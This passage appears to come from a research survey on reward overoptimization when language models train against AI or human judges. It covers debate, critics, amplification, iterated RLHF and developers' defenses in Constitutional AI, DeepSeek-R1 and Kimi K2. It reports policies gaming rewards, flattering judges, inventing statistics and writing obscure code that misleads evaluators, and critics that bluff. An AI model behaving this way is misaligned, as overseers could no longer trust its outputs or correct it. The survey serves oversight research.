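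The solver could still learn because its training depended on differences in reward. The algorithm subtracted the average reward for a problem from each solution's reward, so a general fall in approval cancelled out. A judge that errs more often can therefore provide a better training signal. In an invented example where 90% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 30% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones is right only 36.5% of the time, yet a correct solution earns 0.25 more on average than a wrong one. A judge that accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 90% of the wrong ones is right 86.5% of the time, but a correct solution earns only 0.05 more on average.

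The critic had hacked this judge by the measure that Kenton and colleagues use. But the solver's accuracy, which is its gold reward, was still rising, so the solver was not overoptimized. The danger is that the critic eventually wins almost every time, as it did in the early DeepMind trials without a word limit.

| | DeepMind runs | Qwen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3, 30B |
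| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1, 8B, or the same Qwen3 model |
| Room for improvement | Policy started below 67% accuracy | Policy could already solve most problems |
| Length of reasoning | No stated limit | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last turn | Critic, or solver in debates with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Repetition | Three baseline and four debate runs | One random seed |

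Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training, which they think is why the second team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the solver's later improvement may have come from learning to work within the limit, which even a poor judge could reward. This would also explain why the solver judged alone improved instead of collapsing.

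Critique length is another likely cause. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 768 tokens is about 575 words, nearly four times the longest DeepMind limit. The second team blamed the rules of its game, which let the critic speak last and gave it no reason to be honest. But the DeepMind critic had the same incentive and, in the main runs, also spoke last, so those two rules alone can't explain the difference.

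The second team also ran debates with the Qwen model as its own judge. This judge was almost perfect at the start, and the accuracy curves for the different rewards stayed close together. It also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly. These runs used only one seed, and the team put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline's, so the results can't establish how much debate improves accuracy. The evidence about critics is stronger because it agrees with what the DeepMind team saw when its own critic had no word limit.

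### An earlier success with assigned answers

The first clear benefit from training models to debate came two years earlier, in a setting where debaters had an easier way to help the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

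Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, while training a single consultant to persuade the same judge did not. The trained debaters quoted 96% more text from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. Win rates under this judge and a different one had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge.

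Most of the benefit came from having evidence for both answers, and rebuttals added little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. This experiment therefore doesn't show that a critic can protect a solver from overoptimization. The researchers also assigned the answers, so the experiment couldn't measure whether training improved them.

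### Does the critic have to train?

In the selection experiments with sampled answers, adding a critic helped, but selecting its most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. In the DeepMind runs, critics with frozen weights didn't help, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

Both results can be true. A frozen critic and a frozen judge form a fixed grader, which a solver can learn to exploit just as it exploits a judge alone. Best-of-20 selection is mild enough that it may not find the weaknesses the pair shares. The best-of-20 experiment also benefited from averaging over 50 critiques, while each solution in the DeepMind runs received only one.

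The evidence for the DeepMind result on frozen critics is also limited. The team calls those runs preliminary and gives no figures for them. It accessed the frozen critics through an API and doesn't say how capable they were, so they may have been bad at critiquing these particular problems.

If training the critic is necessary, it may not be because training makes the critiques much better. The DeepMind critics stopped improving early and often bluffed. In a separate experiment, the team kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, with rewards based on the true answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. It could evidently learn more about the solutions than it conveyed to the judge.

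A trained critic could still be useful by adapting as the solver finds new ways to exploit the reward. Kenton and colleagues would expect this, since they hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Freezing a trained critic halfway through a run and continuing to train the solver would test the idea. If accuracy then began to fall, that would indicate that the critic's continued adaptation protects the solver. Neither team reports such a run.

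### Beyond mathematics, and alongside other defenses

Both 2026 experiments measured success by a final mathematical answer. A solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the DeepMind judge was instructed to accept such solutions. A critic that finds a flaw in the reasoning therefore still has to work out whether the answer is wrong. In tasks such as summarizing long documents or open-ended research, an error may be easier to point out but harder to prove, and persuasive writing could count for more. Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on such tasks with a stronger AI judge as the gold standard. That plan has a weakness, since the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' runs never caught the invented rules.

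None of these training runs varied the KL penalty or the number of different judges. Arnesen and colleagues used DPO with a KL weight of 0.5 throughout. Guan and Hou trained a prover against an estimator with a KL penalty of fixed strength. The prover hardly moved from its starting point and its average reward stayed mostly negative, so it never optimized hard enough to need a defense against overoptimization. An overly strong penalty could have contributed, but noisy rewards and incoherent arguments are also likely causes. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than constrained optimization or regular updates to a reward model, but they didn't test either alternative.

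A toy experiment with images comes closest to combining debate with a limit on optimization. A small classifier judged each image from only 4 of its 36 squares. An agent named what the image showed and chose squares to support its claim, either alone or taking turns with an opponent. A search program replaced training, and each player picked at random from the best fraction q of its options. For an agent working alone, the KL divergence of this choice from a random one is log(1/q), which reaches 11 nats when the agent always picks the best of the 58,905 possible sets of squares.

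Against a classifier with fixed weights, the lone agent named the right class less often as it optimized harder, with accuracy falling by 3 to 23 percentage points between random choice and full optimization across six sets of images. With an opponent, accuracy under full optimization stayed within about 4 points of accuracy under random choice, but debate never beat random choice by more than 3 points at any value of q. When squares are chosen at random, the agent bases its claim on the classifier's average output over all possible selections, which works like an ensemble.

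In this setting, debate and the older defenses were almost interchangeable. An opponent made it safe to optimize hard, but not optimizing gave nearly the same accuracy. This may not hold for language models, because a few random squares often reveal what an image shows, while a few random lines from a long proof rarely reveal whether it is correct.

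## Amplification, AI critiques and assisted human judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so researchers have rarely trained a policy on verdicts that people reached with AI help. Most studies measure only whether the help makes people more accurate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024, described this as a gap in the field, because AI help had made supervisors more accurate but the goal is to train more accurate models. The 2026 debate runs began to fill the gap for AI judges. Evidence on assisted human judges and on amplification is still thin, and very little of it covers what happens as optimization continues.

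### What people miss without help

Assistance has to improve on people judging alone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model affects people's judgment of its output. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A reward model scored it, fitted either to human judgments of such arguments or to general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

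The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
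| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The flawed rewards were responsible, because when Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the trained models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they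 had not become careless.

The study compares results only from before and after training, so it can't show whether correctness peaked in between. Just to return the first false-positive rate from 65.1% to its level before training, 41.0%, an assistant would have to correct 37% of the evaluators' wrong acceptances.

### Critiques for human reviewers

OpenAI had started building such assistants before Wen's study. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Labelers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had eight model-written critiques to draw on than when they worked alone.

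Some labelers might have accepted bad critiques. To check, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted ones. The summaries' writers considered a similar share of each group's criticisms valid, 71% for assisted labelers and 73% for unassisted ones. Assistance therefore cut the share of missed flaws from 73% to 55%, a reduction of about a quarter. That is less than the 37% reduction Wen's evaluators would have needed, although the tasks were different and the models are old.

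Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster, which is encouraging for oversight. However, the models could often identify a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink with model size. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether critics would keep up if the critic and the model it criticized were both trained with reinforcement learning.

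### Bugs found and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic with reinforcement learning. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, against it. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

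The critic was itself a policy with a proxy reward, and it could catch more bugs by making more claims. Suppose each claim has a 30% chance of identifying the bug and a 20% chance of describing one that doesn't exist. If claims are independent, a critique with two claims catches the bug 51% of the time and contains at least one invented bug 36% of the time. With five claims, the figures are 83% and 67%. McAleese and colleagues likewise found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

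They used a search procedure to control this trade-off. It repeatedly made the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, then chose among 28 candidate critiques by

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which include more real bugs but also more invented ones. Reinforcement learning without the search led the critic to make fewer, more accurate claims, though it was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. The balance between real and invented bugs therefore depends on how developers optimize the critic. Contractors improved this balance by deleting some of the critic's comments, and together they and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while inventing fewer.

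The best balance for training is unknown. Finding it would require collecting labels and training a policy at each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They did not train any policy on assisted labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but warned that a critic might introduce new, consistent biases that make training worse. For example, if a critic repeatedly objects to a sound coding pattern, labelers may start rejecting it, and the policy may learn to avoid it.

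### When people defer to the assistant

More recent work examines how people use AI assistance. Jain and colleagues found that fact-checkers relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), GPT-4 guided people's research into claims it had made itself, so it could miss the same errors people were looking for.

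Deference matters for overoptimization because it leads different people to make the same errors, which a policy can exploit more easily than scattered ones. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique narrowed the range, but shared help would be expected to have that effect.

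People can also judge critiques of critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped human judges, perhaps because it moved their attention from details to general principles. AI judges seemed to benefit less, and the paper suggests training them to identify critical errors instead of adding up earlier verdicts.

Developers can easily check whether a form of help for judges rewards honesty before they train on it. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) told a model to argue for the right answer and then for the wrong one, and compared how much a judge believed each answer. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after the honest argument and the wrong answer 0.6 after the dishonest one, honesty has an advantage of log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. On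 100 mathematics problems with an AI judge, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. A version of consultancy that let the judge question the consultant did worse than letting the judge decide alone. The method involves no training, so it can't show whether the advantage lasts once a policy learns to exploit the judge.

### A word game with planted flaws

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) follows policies through training in a setting where the researchers knew exactly what the overseer got wrong. They used a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, is given six good words and four bad ones and produces a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

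The overseers were also short programs. A lazy overseer skipped two good words, which made it underrate some clues. A negligent one ignored two bad words and so overrated some clues. A biased one halved the measured similarity of two bad words to the clue, which also tended to make it overrate clues.

The researchers compared three protocols. In the simplest, the overseer estimated the score by itself. In consultancy, the policy listed the good words it was aiming for, and the overseer checked whether the program would guess them all. In the critique protocol, a critic trained alongside the policy named bad words that the program would guess before a listed one, and the overseer checked only those claims. Some runs added an incentive to cheat by rewarding the policy for doing well with the flawed overseer and badly with a flawless one. The table gives the true score after training.

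| Protocol | Flawless overseer | Negligent | Negligent, incentive to cheat | Biased | Biased, incentive to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 3.29 | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | 3.11 | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Critiques fully compensated for negligence, because an overseer that only checks the critic's claims doesn't have to go through the bad words itself. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows directly from their code. No protocol compensated for bias. When a flaw remained, the true score tended to level off while the overseer's score kept rising, but with the incentive to cheat, the true score rose and then fell.

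The trained policies may have done less damage through the remaining flaws under consultancy and critiques only because they had not found the worst exploits. The evidence comes from another experiment in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, which replaced the policy with a best-of-n search that also chose the best possible lists and critiques. With a biased overseer and the incentive to cheat, the true score was 1.16 for the overseer alone, 1.13 with consultancy and 1.16 with critiques.

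The game also makes critiques look safer than they usually are. One commenter pointed out that a critic's strongest possible move is always to name the bad word that limits the score, so the critic gains nothing by inventing a problem. CriticGPT and the critics in debate training were not restricted in this way.

### Amplification and task decomposition

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues remain the basic test of amplification. In one of the five toy problems, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would be after many shuffles. A program acting as the human expert split a question about 20 shuffles into two questions about 10, using the first answer to ask the second. Amplification took modestly more steps than training on true answers, and about twice as much computation per question.

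Two features of the design helped prevent training from going wrong. A source outside the model always gave the correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where an item goes after one shuffle. The copies that answered the other questions used the model's weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches, because early trials suggested this made training more stable. With this averaging, the overseer changed more slowly than the model.

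Even so, errors accumulated as questions got deeper. If an answer depends on five smaller ones that are each right 99% of the time, all five are right only 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues did not look for overoptimization, and their model had no reward to exploit.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) later combined task decomposition with reinforcement learning. Models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family summarized sections of a novel, then summarized those summaries until a single summary covered the whole book. Labelers compared summaries at each level. At the higher levels, they could read the summaries from the level below instead of the book. Reading the book would have made each label more than 50 times as expensive. But a labeler who sees only the lower summaries can't notice an event that those summaries left out.

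Wu and colleagues kept two of the usual defenses, a KL penalty and repeated refitting of the reward model to labels on the newest outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether decomposition makes either unnecessary. Each round of training also changed the summaries that the next level worked from, and the team did not systematically measure the effect. About 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, but we can't tell from the evaluation of finished models whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

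### A reward that changes during training

Refitting the reward model is the simplest way to update an overseer, and Gao and colleagues had calculated that it should raise the gold reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Before each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the current policy's answers, and the team trained a new proxy reward model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method the team tried.

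Results were best when each round restarted from the original policy and fitted the proxy to all the labels collected so far. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping is important when a policy carries over between rounds. The calculation by Gao and colleagues assumes that the policy carries over, but in rounds short enough to avoid lasting damage.

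An ensemble that averaged the reward models from successive rounds worked about as well as the newest model alone, although ensembles did better when the reward models were larger.

Updating the overseer also moves the stopping point. A fixed reward gives a single curve with one peak to stop at, but each update starts a new curve. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at a distance of about 4.5, or 20 nats. Suppose the developer refits the reward model at a distance of 2 and, as Gao and colleagues assume, distances add up and the new curve has the same shape. The new peak is at a total distance of about 6.5, or 42 nats. If the developer instead refits at a distance of 4, the new peak is at about 72 nats.

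A limit of 20 nats would therefore stop useful training in both cases. A limit on movement since the last update would make more sense but is hard to apply when the overseer changes at every step, as in amplification or in debate with a learning critic. The proxy score doesn't help either, because scores from different reward models may not share a scale. The developer still needs a gold measure that stays the same throughout.

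Fresh labels help only if the labeler stays accurate on the policy's new answers. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition in every round. The people in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained than before. Refitting a reward model to their new labels could therefore reinforce the policy's misleading answers. None of these studies tested whether AI help would prevent that.

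## What developers report from large-scale training with AI feedback

Companies that train models for release use AI feedback on a far larger scale than most experiments do, and some have published the defenses they used. They rarely publish results from a matching run without the defense, so their reports are better evidence of where reward hacking appeared than of what stopped it.

### Softer labels in Constitutional AI

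In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that overtraining on AI labels made their models respond too harshly to harmful prompts or add stock reassurances to most answers. When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, one model rejected the idea at length and then assured the user of their worth.

Most of the remedies changed the labels. A feedback model compared two responses and gave a probability that each was the less harmful one. Using these probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, however, it usually settled on one response, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The team therefore limited them to between 0.2 and 0.8, which helped slightly, and then to between 0.4 and 0.6, which helped more.

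The narrower limit greatly reduces differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label with probability p corresponds to a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for 99% but only 0.4 for 60%. The reward model still learns which response the feedback model preferred, but almost nothing about how confident it was. Under a KL penalty, dividing every reward difference by 11 has the same effect as making the penalty 11 times stronger. Because the limit did not apply to the human labels for helpfulness, it also gave harmlessness less weight relative to helpfulness, which alone could have made the answers less extreme.

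Bai and colleagues also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single principle throughout. This resembles an ensemble whose members share one model and differ only in their instructions. It can average out quirks in the wording of individual principles, but not the feedback model's own biases. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers also seemed to help. They describe the effects on the policy's answers as qualitative impressions and give no figures.

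Human labels also caused problems in the same study. When crowdworkers compared models from different stages of training, they judged the model trained entirely on human labels to be less harmless late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had learned to evade sensitive questions. Its labels came from a period when workers chose the more harmless response, while workers in the new tests had instructions to prefer an explanation over an evasion. For the AI labels, the team could reduce this mismatch between labels and intent by writing different principles.

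### Four hundred steps in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek limited how long its policy trained on AI judgments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

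Rules can't measure helpfulness, so the team trained a reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The team also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. These steps reduce random errors and biases from response order and length, but any other consistent preference of DeepSeek-V3's passes into the reward. Constitutional AI did the opposite of keeping only clear differences, because it made confident verdicts count for less. Neither company compared the two approaches.

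In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. It published a graph in which the helpfulness reward rises while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. By contrast, DeepSeek trained a related model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with only rule-based rewards, and that model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

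The graph is direct evidence that a reward learned from AI labels can mislead a developer during the training of a major model. But Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward model, or training on conversation may have displaced some of its programming skill. In either case, testing a skill that a program can check revealed a decline that the reward did not. Such tests would miss damage confined to writing or advice.

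A limit on training steps also limits how often a trick can be rewarded. If each step used 512 answers, as in the first stage of training, 400 steps used about 205,000. A trick that earned a reward in one answer in 500 would have been rewarded about 400 times. In small experiments by Lyu and colleagues, tricks spread after a judge had rewarded them between 234 and 804 times. If that range held for a much larger model, which nobody has tested, a 400-step limit would keep rare tricks from spreading but not common ones.

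The finished model did well, but its scores are weak evidence about the limit. Over the whole last stage, its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. The team collected DeepSeek-V3's comparisons using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the benchmark resembled the reward. The Codeforces gain is more reassuring, but it may have come from the first 1,300 steps, which used no preference rewards.

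### A penalty that follows the policy

DeepSeek gave its KL penalty a weight of 0.001. That was the lowest weight Liu and colleagues tested, and none of the weights they tested stopped their policy from hacking its judge. In the first stage of training, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved after each replacement more than how far it moved overall. DeepSeek kept most of the same settings for the second stage.

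Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, went further with its model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and training then minimized the average of

(r − r̄ − τ log(new probability / old probability))²,

where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt and τ sets the strength of the restraint. The old probability comes from the policy that wrote the answers, so the reference moves with every round. The loss reaches zero when training has multiplied each answer's probability by exp((r − r̄)/τ). Suppose τ is 1 and an answer scores 0.1 above average. One round makes it about 10% more likely, but 100 rounds with the same lead would make it about 22,000 times more likely. The formula keeps each step small without limiting the total distance, and Moonshot's stated reason for it is stable learning.

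Moonshot used a similar restraint in its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalizing the policy by the square of the same log ratio and ignoring any token whose ratio falls outside a set range. Moonshot found that ignoring those tokens was essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls. It wanted to correct for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them, which is a separate problem from reward hacking.

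Other developers have left the penalty out. Ackermann and colleagues cite the training of GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. Much recent training uses answers that a program can check, so leaving out the penalty does not necessarily show that AI judges have become safe to optimize against. Developers who include the penalty may not be relying on it to prevent reward hacking.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

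For writing and other tasks without checkable answers, Kimi K2 ranked its own answers against several rubrics. Some rubrics covered general values, such as clarity, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot added two rules to eliminate reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why it is good.

The second rule targets a trick that appeared in several experiments, including the fake praise in the debate study by Kenton and colleagues. The rule probably blocks the obvious versions, but Lyu and colleagues found that a policy switched to a new trick within 20 steps after the first stopped working. Kimi K2's training uses a similar check for instruction following. A program verifies requirements such as length, an AI judge assesses the rest, and another check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed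 the instructions.

Moonshot's report also acknowledges a drawback of the rubrics. They penalize disclaimers and hedging and reward direct answers, so the critic may favor confident answers to questions that are still open. A policy trained on the critic's judgments may then overstate its certainty. Rules meant to prevent one kind of hacking may therefore have created an error that the policy can exploit.

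Moonshot also kept retraining the critic, using the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers and the results of those attempts. The company wanted the critic's standards to keep pace with the policy, and what the critic learned to carry over to subjective tasks. Gao and colleagues recommended similar refitting, but Moonshot's fresh labels come from different tasks than the ones the critic mainly judges, and learning to recognize a wrong proof may not teach a critic to recognize flattery. Rentschler and Roberts did prevent a self-grading policy from collapsing by showing it some correct answers, but those answers were for the same kind of problem.

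Moonshot used two further measures that may limit reward hacking, although it gives other reasons for them. During reinforcement learning, it also trained the policy on hand-picked examples, so that the policy would not forget them or adapt too closely to a narrow range of tasks. To save computation, it set a length limit for each type of task, and cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it.

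### More graders in 2026

By 2026, Moonshot had extended AI grading beyond chat to programming, web searches and finished documents. For Kimi K2.5, it graded all four with *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out an assessment. Where a program could check the result, Moonshot used the AI grade in addition to that check. The graders assessed qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance.

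The company used several alternative rubrics for these graders "to mitigate reward hacking and overfitting to a single preference signal". Its report does not explain how the company combines the grades or whether it ever applies two rubrics to the same answer. If it does, a trick has to satisfy both rubrics. If each rubric covers a different kind of task, the policy is still trained against a single fixed rubric for each kind.

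Moonshot also found that models trained under strict length limits often failed to benefit when later allowed to write longer answers, so it alternated between phases with and without a limit when training Kimi K2.5. In a test on an earlier model, this alternation shortened answers by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance.

Other companies appear to be moving in the same direction. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 alongside Kimi K2 as models whose developers used rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. DeepSeek trained V4 with a generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. This is consistent with its earlier policy, which ruled out learned rewards only for reasoning tasks. The survey adds that developers often document such practices only partly.

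### The comparisons developers publish

| Model | Source of reward | Defense | Developer's reason | Comparison reported with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Reward model fitted to AI and human labels | Label probabilities between 40% and 60% | Less extreme responses | Described in words |
| Constitutional AI | Same | 16 principles, drawn at random | More robust scores | Described in words |
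| DeepSeek-R1 | Reward model fitted to DeepSeek-V3's verdicts | Preference rewards in the last 400 steps only | Reward hacking in longer training | Graph of reward rising as programming falls |
| Kimi K2 | The model's own rankings | Rules against praise and self-justification | Eliminating reward hacking | None |
| Kimi K2 | Same | Critic retrained on checkable tasks | Keeping the critic in step with the policy | None |
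| Kimi K2.5 | Generative reward models | Several alternative rubrics | Reward hacking and overfitting to one signal | None |

DeepSeek and Moonshot both published proper comparisons for other parts of their training. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. The reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming scores. Moonshot trained small models with and without a change to its optimizer. Cost alone probably doesn't explain the missing comparisons for defenses, since DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1's own training at $82,000, excluding R1-Zero and data preparation. A developer may have tested a defense privately or judged it cheap enough to keep without a test.

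A model's success after release doesn't show which defenses worked. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers, ahead of every other open model. Those votes reflect the combined effect of the rubrics, the retrained critic, the length limits and everything else about the model. Users may also prefer an answer for the wrong reasons, as with the ratings behind the flattering version of GPT-4o.

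Reports of failure deserve more trust than reports of success, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own method. Constitutional AI describes harsh answers, and DeepSeek reported falling programming scores. In both cases, the policy trained against a fixed reward model fitted to AI labels. These reports don't show how soon a policy would hack a critic that keeps learning, like Kimi K2's.

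When a report doesn't mention a defense, that is even weaker evidence about whether the developer used it. Lambert notes that large companies keep much of the leading research private. Early stopping is especially easy to leave out of a report, because a developer who saves several versions of a model during training and releases the best one has in effect stopped early.
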